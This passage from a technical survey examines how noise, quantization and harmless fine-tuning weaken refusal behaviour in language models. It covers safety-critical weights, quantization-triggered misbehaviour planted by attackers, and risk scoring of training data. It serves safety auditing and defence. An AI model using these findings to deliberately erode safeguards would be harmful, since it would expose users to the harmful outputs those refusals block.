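Researchers can also choose which weights to disturb. Early work used methods from pruning, the practice of removing weights a model can do without. Wei and colleagues (2024) used pruning scores to look for the parts of a network that matter most for safety. One of these scores, SNIP, estimates how setting a weight to zero would affect the loss by multiplying the weight by the slope of the loss with respect to it.

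In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with the average safety of the model's own replies. Their score, Expected Safety Impact, multiplies the slope of that average by the typical spread of the weights. They ranked the weights using AdvBench requests, then added Gaussian noise to the top-ranked ones and measured compliance on HarmBench, which tested whether the ranking held for new requests. The table gives compliance rates after they added noise to 1% of the weights.

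| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by Expected Safety Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |

For the smaller Llama model, noise on the top 0.1% of the weights raised compliance to 42.4%, while noise on a random 5% raised it to only 16.5%. The important weights tended to be in the attention value matrices of the middle layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parts, they were more often in the late layers.

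This is strong evidence that disturbing the same number of weights can have very different effects, but weaker evidence that the ranking identifies *the* safety weights. The score is a first-order estimate, and zero-mean noise has no average effect to first order because it is as likely to make a model safer as less safe. The consistent rise in compliance must therefore come from higher-order effects that the score leaves out.

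Small noise would be even less useful for finding a single critical weight. If a model stopped producing sensible text whenever one particular weight became zero, noise equal to 5% of each weight's size would almost never reveal this, because it would leave that weight close to its old value.

### The odds of meeting a bad direction

If 300 independent random perturbations of a given size all leave refusals intact, a developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such perturbations would break them. This bound applies only to perturbations from the same distribution, so it does not cover fine-tuning, whose updates come from a different one.

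Testing more random directions hardly helps. In a model with seven billion weights, the chance that a random unit vector has a component above even 0.001 along any one fixed direction is less than one in $10^{1500}$. Gradient descent doesn't rely on chance, because it computes the direction in which to change the weights.

Averages over noise also reveal little about rare directions in which the loss rises steeply. Liu and colleagues measure robustness by the average rise in loss when they add Gaussian noise to every weight. For small noise, this average is proportional to the sum of the loss's curvatures, as in the random-update calculation. If a billion directions each have curvature 0.000001, the sum is 1,000. Raising one curvature to 100 increases the sum by only 10%, but a small step in that direction then raises the loss 100 million times as much.

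Random noise does lead to one true guarantee, through a technique called randomized smoothing. Let $\bar c(\theta)$ be the compliance rate averaged over many copies of the model, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ on every weight. An update $\Delta$ shifts this whole cloud of copies. If the shift is short, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, and the average can't change much:

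$$\bigl|\bar c(\theta + \Delta) - \bar c(\theta)\bigr| \;\le\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\Delta\|}{2s}\right) - 1 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for every update of that length, including one from an attacker.

However, the guarantee covers only tiny updates. It ensures a change below 10 percentage points only for updates up to $0.25\,s$ long. The noise on seven billion weights is about $84{,}000\,s$ long, so the longest covered update is about three millionths of the noise's length. Even if a model tolerated noise equal to 20% of its weight norm, the guarantee would cover updates only up to 0.00006% of that norm. The DPO updates that Shiromani measured were roughly 170 to 1,700 times longer than this limit. The bound also applies to the average over noisy copies, whereas a developer releases a single copy without the noise.

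## Compressed copies and matched rounding errors

Quantization gives researchers a cleaner test of how weight changes affect behavior than fine-tuning does. They have the original model and can compute the change to every weight exactly, and no new training data can teach the model different answers. They can also create other weight errors of exactly the same size and check whether behavior changes in the same way.

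### Rounding to sixteen values

A 4-bit number has sixteen possible values, so a 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of sixteen levels. A common method splits each weight matrix into small groups, often of 64 weights, and spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight in the group. If those two weights are −0.30 and 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10, −0.07 to −0.05, and 0.01 to 0. The errors are −0.02, +0.02 and −0.01, and no error in the group can be larger than 0.025 in either direction.

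One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 3.0, the levels would be 0.22 apart and errors could reach 0.11. Smaller groups limit this problem but use more memory, because the copy must store the spacing and starting point of each group. An 8-bit copy has 256 levels, so its spacing is 17 times finer than that of a 4-bit copy.

Rounding to 4 bits is not a small update by the measures used for fine-tuning. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that rounding changed a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its norm in two 3-billion-parameter models. That is over half the relative distance that Shiromani measured for supervised fine-tuning, and roughly 90 times the largest DPO updates.

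Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to help choose the rounded values. The sample text affects the rounding error, but it doesn't train the model toward new answers.

### Flips and the square root of KL divergence

Felicio's 802 altered copies covered nine kinds of perturbation, including rounding, pruning, layer removal and Gaussian noise. Their flip rate was typically about 1.05 times total variation. Each copy received the same text as the original at every position, so an early disagreement did not affect later inputs.

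Flips also grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence. Suppose a copy shifts the gap between the two leading scores by 0.1 at every position, in a random direction. The top choice flips wherever the gap was below 0.1 and the shift favors the second choice. If small gaps are spread about evenly, doubling the shift to 0.2 flips twice as many choices. KL divergence roughly quadruples, because for two equally likely tokens it is about one eighth of the squared shift, or 0.00125 nats at 0.1 and 0.005 nats at 0.2.

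Total variation grows in proportion to the shift, just as flips do. A short calculation for two competing tokens also explains why the two numbers are nearly equal. Let $g$ be the margin between the two scores, $\rho$ the share of positions per unit of margin, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A small shift $\varepsilon$ moves probability $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)\,\varepsilon$ from one token to the other. If $\rho$ is the same at every margin, average total variation is

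$$\rho\,\varepsilon\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg \;=\; \tfrac12\,\rho\,\varepsilon .$$

The flip rate is also $\tfrac12\rho\,\varepsilon$, because a share $\rho\,\varepsilon$ of positions have margins small enough for a shift to close, and half of the shifts go toward a tie. In real models, large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio. Felicio found that these two effects nearly cancel.

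KL divergence is harder to convert into flips because the conversion uses the square root at each position, while reports give only the mean divergence over positions. Suppose two copies each have a mean divergence of 0.01 nats over 100 positions. If the first has 0.01 nats at every position, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If the second has 1 nat at one position and none elsewhere, that average is 0.01, and at most one choice can flip. Worked solutions in school mathematics resemble the second case because most of their tokens are nearly certain.

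The number of flips per unit of $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ therefore varied about fourfold across Felicio's models and texts. At a mean divergence of 0.01 nats, about 1.3% to 5.7% of top choices could flip. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence was lower for the copy with more flips in 10.8% of these pairs, and total variation was lower for that copy in 1.3%. For copies of one model on one text, both measures ranked almost every pair correctly.

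The square-root relation held for values up to about 0.25 nats, a range that includes most 4-bit copies made by simple rounding. At 2 bits, almost every top choice changed.

Felicio's study did not test fine-tuning, and its results may not carry over. The compression methods pushed close margins toward a tie about as often as away from one, but training can push many margins in the same direction.

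A flip rate also doesn't measure how much the changed choices matter. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same divergence on school mathematics and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Which choices flip

Flips are concentrated in questions where the original model was unsure. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) studied two Cloudflare models that choose one answer from a fixed list. The smaller model, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters), gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions contained 86 to 90% of the flips in its two 4-bit copies and 98 to 100% in its two 8-bit copies. But one of the 4-bit copies also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident.

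Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found the same pattern in reward models, which score answers so that a training program or a user can pick the best one. They modeled the rounding error as Gaussian noise in the difference between two scores. If that difference was $m$ before rounding and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the preference flips with probability

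$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma_m}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to one standard deviation gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin of three gives 0.13%. Between 89 and 100% of the flips they observed had margins below two standard deviations. In one family, the share of comparisons with such small margins fell from 24.9% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% for one with 8 billion, which helps explain why small models changed more of their decisions.

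The formula predicts the flip rate well for some models but is not a guarantee. In the main experiment, it overestimated the overall flip rate in all 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method. But it underestimated the rate for one language model that judged answers in text, predicting 23.6% when the true rate was 37.6%.

Flips concentrate at small margins, which suggests that compression mostly enlarges weaknesses the original model already had. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tests this on agents that call software tools. Rounding mostly produced more of the wrong calls the original model already made, and only 0.18% were new. Refusals may behave similarly. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that broke under 4-bit rounding were the weakest ones in the original model.

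### Flips without any compression

Some flips in a test of a compressed model are not caused by compression. Computers round intermediate results, so the same weights can give slightly different scores when the software adds numbers in a different order. To measure how often such flips occur, Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server, changed the program that runs the model (the engine), changed how many requests it processed together, and swapped one of its low-level routines. They compared the results on the same 2,400 decisions.

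| Change | Flips, 9-billion model | Flips, 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Different engine, no quantization | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Larger batches of requests | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Different low-level routine | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit quantization | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

4-bit quantization has an effect clearly above the background for both models, but the effect of 8-bit quantization can be close to it. On the smaller model, the mildest 8-bit copy flipped 21 decisions, while restarting a 4-bit copy flipped 20. The background varies between systems, and one engine gave identical results after every restart, so developers have to measure it on their own system.

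Many of these flips cancel out in the accuracy score because some decisions improve while others get worse. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy of the larger model changed 1,000 answers. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly and corrected 430 others, so accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points.

### A rare behavior within a small average

A rare behavior can become many times more common even when the KL divergence is very small. Suppose an original model produces some harmful behavior in one response in a million, and an altered copy produces it in one in a hundred. A service that gives a million responses a day would go from about one case a day to about 10,000.

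To find the smallest divergence that allows this change, sort all possible responses into those that show the behavior and those that don't. Write $a$ for the old probability of the behavior and $b$ for the new one. The divergence between the two-outcome distributions is

$$d(a \,\|\, b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} .$$

Merging responses into two groups can lower KL divergence but never raise it, so the divergence between the full response distributions is at least as large as the two-group divergence. The two are equal if the copy preserves the relative probabilities of responses within each group.

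With $a = 0.000001$ and $b = 0.01$, the divergence from old to new is

$$0.000001 \times \ln(0.0001) + 0.999999 \times \ln\frac{0.999999}{0.99} \approx -0.000009 + 0.010049 \approx 0.010 \text{ nats}.$$

In the other direction it is

$$0.01 \times \ln(10{,}000) + 0.99 \times \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.0921 - 0.0099 \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

The old-to-new divergence is small because it averages over the old model's responses, which almost never show the behavior. Nearly all of it comes from ordinary responses becoming 1% less likely. The new-to-old divergence is more sensitive, but it grows only logarithmically as the old rate falls. If the old rate were one in a billion, the old-to-new divergence would stay at 0.010 nats and the new-to-old divergence would rise to only 0.15 nats.

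These figures are for whole responses, and the divergence of a response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. For responses of 100 tokens, 0.010 nats is an average of 0.0001 nats per token. In Felicio's measurements, simple rounding to 8 bits typically produced 0.0009 nats per token, and rounding to 4 bits produced 0.108. An average that looks excellent for a compressed model is therefore large enough to allow this increase in harmful behavior.

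Ordinary computing noise is also larger than both figures. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite measurements by Lu and Ni, who changed only the order in which a server added numbers and found divergences of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per response. A limit on KL divergence low enough to exclude the harmful change could therefore reject an unchanged model running on slightly different software.

This calculation shows what a small divergence allows, not what compression usually does. A developer who knows which behavior to look for can test for it directly, with a 95% chance that at least one of 300 responses from the altered model shows it. An average over all responses is much less useful when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

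### Errors of equal size

Kaya tested whether 4-bit rounding changes refusals because of its exact errors or only because of their size. If only size mattered, other perturbations of the same size would shift a model's refusals in the same direction.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In the first setting, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then checked whether the model continued with harmful content. This tests how easily refusal fails once a reply has begun to comply. In the second setting, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. A larger language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

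In each comparison, the original and the copy answered the same prompts. An 8-bit copy served as a control because it predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original. In the first setting, the 8-bit copies changed the wording of most replies and the judge's verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts. The verdicts changed in both directions, so the overall rates moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. A changed verdict on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a change in safety, so Kaya relied on the shift in the overall rate.

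The 4-bit copies showed two clear shifts, in opposite directions. With a compliant opening, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% (6.2 points, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 9.8). Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift in that setting, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% (10.3 points, with an interval of 6.2 to 14.0). Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

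Llama's 4-bit copy did not become better at recognizing harmful requests. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance and did not correct it for multiple testing.

In the main experiment, Kaya replaced the real rounding error with other errors of the same size, adding each one to the original weights. In the small example above, the errors were −0.02, +0.02 and −0.01. A *mirrored* error reverses the signs, giving +0.02, −0.02 and +0.01. A *shuffled* error assigns the same numbers to different weights in the group. A *Gaussian* error uses random numbers scaled to the same norm. Kaya also tried the real error at half and twice its size. The table gives the resulting shifts in percentage points.

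| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shuffled and Gaussian errors changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. The mirrored errors moved compliance in the opposite direction from the real ones. Neither mirrored result was significant alone, but each differed clearly from the result for the real error. The size of the errors therefore does not explain the shifts by itself.

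Individual random errors still matter. For Llama, three of the six draws produced shifts of 6 to 7 points, each with an interval that excluded zero. The average over random perturbations was close to zero because large shifts in opposite directions nearly canceled. A safety basin that looks flat on average could still contain such shifts.

The results also don't establish that rounding is more dangerous than random noise of the same size. If the real error were a seventh random draw, it would fall outside the range of the other six about two times in seven. Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real copy had already shown a shift, which makes an extreme result more likely. The sign reversal and the steady change with size are better evidence that the direction depends on the exact error.

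### Half the error, half the shift

Kaya found that compliance changed almost in proportion to the size of the error, as local theory predicts for a small step in a fixed direction. Over the tested range, a full unit of rounding error raised compliance by about 4.6 points for Qwen and lowered it by about 7.2 points for Llama.

Kaya also measured how much worse each copy was at predicting the original model's replies to harmless prompts. For Llama, the real error raised the loss by 0.038 nats per token, while the half-size error raised it by only 0.005. Yet the half-size error lowered compliance by 5.8 points, more than half of the real error's effect. A check of the model's general predictions would probably miss this drop in compliance.

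Applying half the rounding error to Qwen caused about a quarter of the full error's likelihood loss but nearly half of its rise in harmful replies. This mismatch resembles the square-root relation between flips and divergence. As an update shrinks, its divergence falls faster than its effect on refusals.

If the proportionality were perfect, the mirrored error would have raised Llama's compliance by 10.3 points instead of 3.7. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift would have the same sign if the error were reversed.

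Neither the number of bits nor the likelihood loss predicted the shift in behavior across formats. The 4-bit format MXFP4 caused the largest likelihood loss in every model. It lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 16.0 points but barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's replies to requests with a compliant opening. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format, shifted neither model, although it stores about 5 bits per weight, the same as another format that did shift Qwen.

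Kaya also tested whether the refusal direction could explain the difference. Qwen's real 4-bit copy moved the internal state toward compliance, but MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian errors moved it more than three quarters as far without significantly raising compliance. For Llama, the error at twice its normal size moved the internal state toward compliance but caused the largest fall in compliance. A developer therefore could not have used this measurement to decide which copies needed testing.

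These results cover three small models from two companies, and Kaya tested the full set of controls in only two cases. Six random draws per case give only a rough idea of how much an error of that size can change behavior. Kaya always chose the most likely token and stopped replies after 128 tokens, whereas deployed models usually sample and write longer answers.

The size of Qwen's shift also depends on who judges the replies. Kaya, the only human annotator, labeled 800 of them without knowing which came from the compressed copies. Based on these labels, harmful replies rose by 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and Kaya counted more of these as harmful than the language-model judge did. The jailbreak results have no human labels.

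### Why audits of refusal disagree

Studies of compressed models reach opposite conclusions about safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters in several formats. In nine compressed copies, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of ordinary answers stayed stable or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. No Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate, as graded by a language model, changed by more than 2.73 points.

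Prasad and Pal (2026) found in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that 4-bit AWQ quantization either lowered compliance or left it unchanged in seven of nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

The ranking of compression methods can also differ between models. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) compared three 4-bit methods using 1,067 difficult safety questions. QUIK was the safest of the three on Llama-3.1-8B, with 93.3% of answers safe, compared with 93.1% for the original model. On Mistral-7B, it was the least safe, and the share of safe answers fell from 84.8% to 76.4%.

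Kaya's experiment offers a simple explanation for much of this disagreement. Each compressed copy has its own rounding error, which can make the model refuse more or less often. Two audits may test models with the same name and number of bits but different rounding errors. Some methods use sample text to choose the rounded values, so the choice of text can also change the error.

The differences between models probably also depend on their margins. A model with many borderline refusals can lose more refusals from the same shift in scores, which would fit the large change in SmolLM3-3B. None of these audits measured the margins of individual refusals, so this part of the explanation is untested.

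Some properties of compression damage also seem much more stable than its effect on refusals. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different 3- and 4-bit methods tended to do the most damage on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. A developer may therefore be able to predict which texts a compressed copy will model badly without knowing whether its refusals will become stronger or weaker.

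Differences in prompts and test size add to the disagreement. Kaya's 4-bit Llama behaved like the original when its reply was started for it with a compliant opening, but refused more often when it wrote the opening itself. In a first test on 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original, which alone would have suggested a large loss of safety. On 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

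Random sampling makes individual results even less stable. Prasad and Pal found that higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's word choices more random, often changed the safety verdicts of vulnerable models even when their average compliance rates changed little.

All of these studies examined ordinary compression, but an attacker who chooses the original weights can cause worse drift. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave after quantization. A compression format's good record is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted source will behave well once compressed.

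Refusals can change even when the weight distance is zero. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the temporary memory in which a model stores earlier tokens, leaving the weights unchanged. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

Kadadekar also looked for an internal measurement that could identify the unsafe copies. The refusal direction hardly moved in any copy tested, including those whose refusals collapsed, and changes in first-token uncertainty were no more useful. Kadadekar got better results from a score that compares the length and opening words of a copy's refusals with those of the original model. It flagged all ten copies that had lost refusals while keeping similar quality, including one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. Kadadekar chose the cutoff using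 the same 45 copies, so the score would need recalibration elsewhere, and computing it still requires running the compressed model on harmful prompts.

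## Which measurements predict loss of refusal after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals in some models and leaves them intact in others. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the LoRA runs on seven of the models, compliance rose this much in all 21 runs on everyday instructions from Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly and 15 of 21 on a set of coding instructions. It almost never did in runs on school mathematics or medical exam questions, though mathematics raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

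Compliance also varied with the random seed. Three runs with the same model, data and settings differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A measurement based only on the training data and settings therefore can't predict this variation.

### Weight distance and output divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues made the most direct comparison of weight measures with output measures, although they measured loss of ability, not loss of refusal. Because they needed many complete training runs, they used a small three-layer network. They trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the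 curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, from original to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, from new to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
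| Activation change, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

The best predictor was an output divergence measured on digits, the new task, so it needed no data from the task the network was forgetting. The Fisher-weighted distance used data from the old task but was a much worse predictor. One likely reason is that complete training runs moved the weights beyond the range where a quadratic approximation works.

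A further experiment suggests that the link between KL divergence and forgetting isn't a coincidence. Many labelings of the digits satisfy the parity rule, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the one closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had caused less than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels.

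There is less evidence from language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They then tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, none of which measures refusal. KL divergence on the new task predicted the losses on these benchmarks with an $R^2$ of 0.71. They gave no such figure for weight distance in language models, so the numerical comparison of the two measures comes only from the small classifier.

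*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relation in small Llama and Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the average drop on other tasks (a linear $R^2$ of about 0.27). The average included two safety benchmarks, so it is somewhat more relevant to refusal. Reinforcement learning had both the lower divergence and the smaller drop in every comparison, but among the supervised runs, higher divergence often went with a smaller drop.

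Their figures also show why a developer can't set one limit on KL divergence for all fine-tuning jobs. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and lowered scores on other tasks by 14.0 points. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 but lowered those scores by only 0.9 points. Each divergence was measured on its own task's prompts, so the two aren't on a common scale.

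Penalizing divergence during training doesn't reliably protect a model either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested such a penalty on chat models trained on synthetic news articles. Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score fell from 72.7 to 64.4 without the penalty and only to 70.0 with it. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it.

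The new task usually contains no harmful requests, so a model's divergence on that task can stay low even if the model stops refusing such requests.

### Movement toward a harmful fine-tune

The direction of a weight update may predict loss of refusal better than its size. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers and using the resulting weight update as a "danger direction." A "safety direction" came from applying DPO to pairs of safer and less safe answers. Moving the original weights along the danger direction made the model steadily less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer.

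They then fine-tuned models on Dolly or Alpaca and projected the total weight change onto each direction during training. If $\hat V$ is a direction scaled to length 1, the projection after $t$ steps is $\langle \theta_t - \theta_0, \hat V\rangle$. In three models and on both datasets, the projection onto the danger direction rose throughout training, while the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero or fell slightly.

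Safety and the projection changed at different rates. As Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the projection first rose from 0 to about 6 while a safety score from a reward model fell only from 5 to 4. The projection then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues compare this to leaving the safety basin. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell more evenly during training on Alpaca, so the two-stage pattern isn't universal.

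The difference in training methods may confound the contrast between the two directions. The danger direction and the harmless updates came from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from DPO. Two supervised updates may resemble each other because of the training method, regardless of the data. A safety direction from supervised training on refusals would make a fairer comparison.

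### A risk score for each training example

Wang and colleagues also use the directions to score individual training examples. For an example $z$, they compute the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that a single gradient step would make to each adapted matrix $m$, scale it to length 1, and add up the differences between its projections:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle .$$

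The score relies on a first-order approximation. A gradient step on $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Its dot product with a direction $V$ is therefore about $\eta$ times the drop in loss on $z$ if the weights moved by $V$. A positive product with the danger direction means that the harmfully trained model assigns the example's answer a higher probability than the starting model does. The score roughly compares how likely the answer is under the harmful and safe models, although scaling each matrix separately makes the correspondence inexact.

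To test the score, they ranked all the examples in a dataset, took 1,000 from each of five risk levels, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives compliance rates for a danger direction built from the BeaverTails collection.

| Model and data | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Least risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
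| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

This is strong evidence because it tests the prediction by training on the selected data. Compliance fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 rankings, including those that used a second danger direction built from other harmful data. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ordered the groups correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Small gaps between neighboring groups deserve less weight, given how much compliance varied between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

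Much of the risk could be predicted without the weights. A reward model that graded the safety of each training example produced an average gap of 43.8 points between the riskiest and least risky groups, compared with 49.9 for the weight-based score, but it was much worse at ordering the groups in between. The weight-based score also depends on the weights at which the developer computes the gradients. Starting from weights at which safety was less sensitive to the two directions reduced compliance in the riskiest Qwen group on Dolly from 71.3% to 38.4%.

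A low score doesn't guarantee that training on an example is safe. Guo and colleagues used a related measure to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on these examples still raised the compliance of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Wang and colleagues used LoRA in their main tests, which may explain why their least risky groups did so little damage. Even if a measure ranks examples correctly, the harm done by the lowest-ranked ones can depend on the training method.

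### The dispute over a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for a separate set of weight directions that refusals depend on, and didn't find one. If there were such a set, a developer could watch only those directions.

One study started with two updates to a base model, one that turns it into an aligned model and one from training it only on safe answers. For each weight matrix, the study took the directions in which each update was largest as a candidate safety subspace. It then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the new update that lay in that subspace.

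The subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested contained about the same share of the squared length of the harmful update as of the mathematics update. A subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the harmful update. Keeping the subspace's directions affected both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy more than keeping random directions did. When they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the update inside the subspace, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy both increased less.

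They also compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold perpendicular unit vectors for the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of two updates, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. In the aligned models, the mathematics update overlapped most with the harmful update. In the models trained only on safe answers, it overlapped most with the safety update.

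These findings seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Suppose a harmful fine-tune changes three weights by $(3, 1, 0)$ and a harmless one changes them by $(3, 0, 1)$, where the first weight affects how readily the model answers any request. The harmless update's projection onto the harmful one is 2.85, or 90% of the harmless update's length, so it appears to move the model strongly toward harmful behavior. But subtracting that projection leaves $(0.3, -0.9, 1)$, which removes most of what the harmless training taught the model. A harmless update can therefore have a large projection onto a harmful one without containing a separate harmful part that can be removed.

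The projection is a reasonable warning sign if the shared movement itself weakens refusals. Otherwise, it will also flag fine-tunes that keep their refusals. Wang and colleagues tracked the projection on Alpaca and Dolly, which usually weaken refusals, so their curves provide little evidence about false alarms. Tracking it during mathematics training would be a better test. The overlap score from local theory failed a similar test when it rated mathematics as low-risk for a model that mathematics made much less safe.

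The negative result is limited too, because Ponkshe and colleagues defined their subspaces by how far training had moved the weights, not by how strongly refusals responded. A direction along which the weights moved little but which had a large effect on refusals could lie outside every subspace they tested.

### Curvature in the last layers

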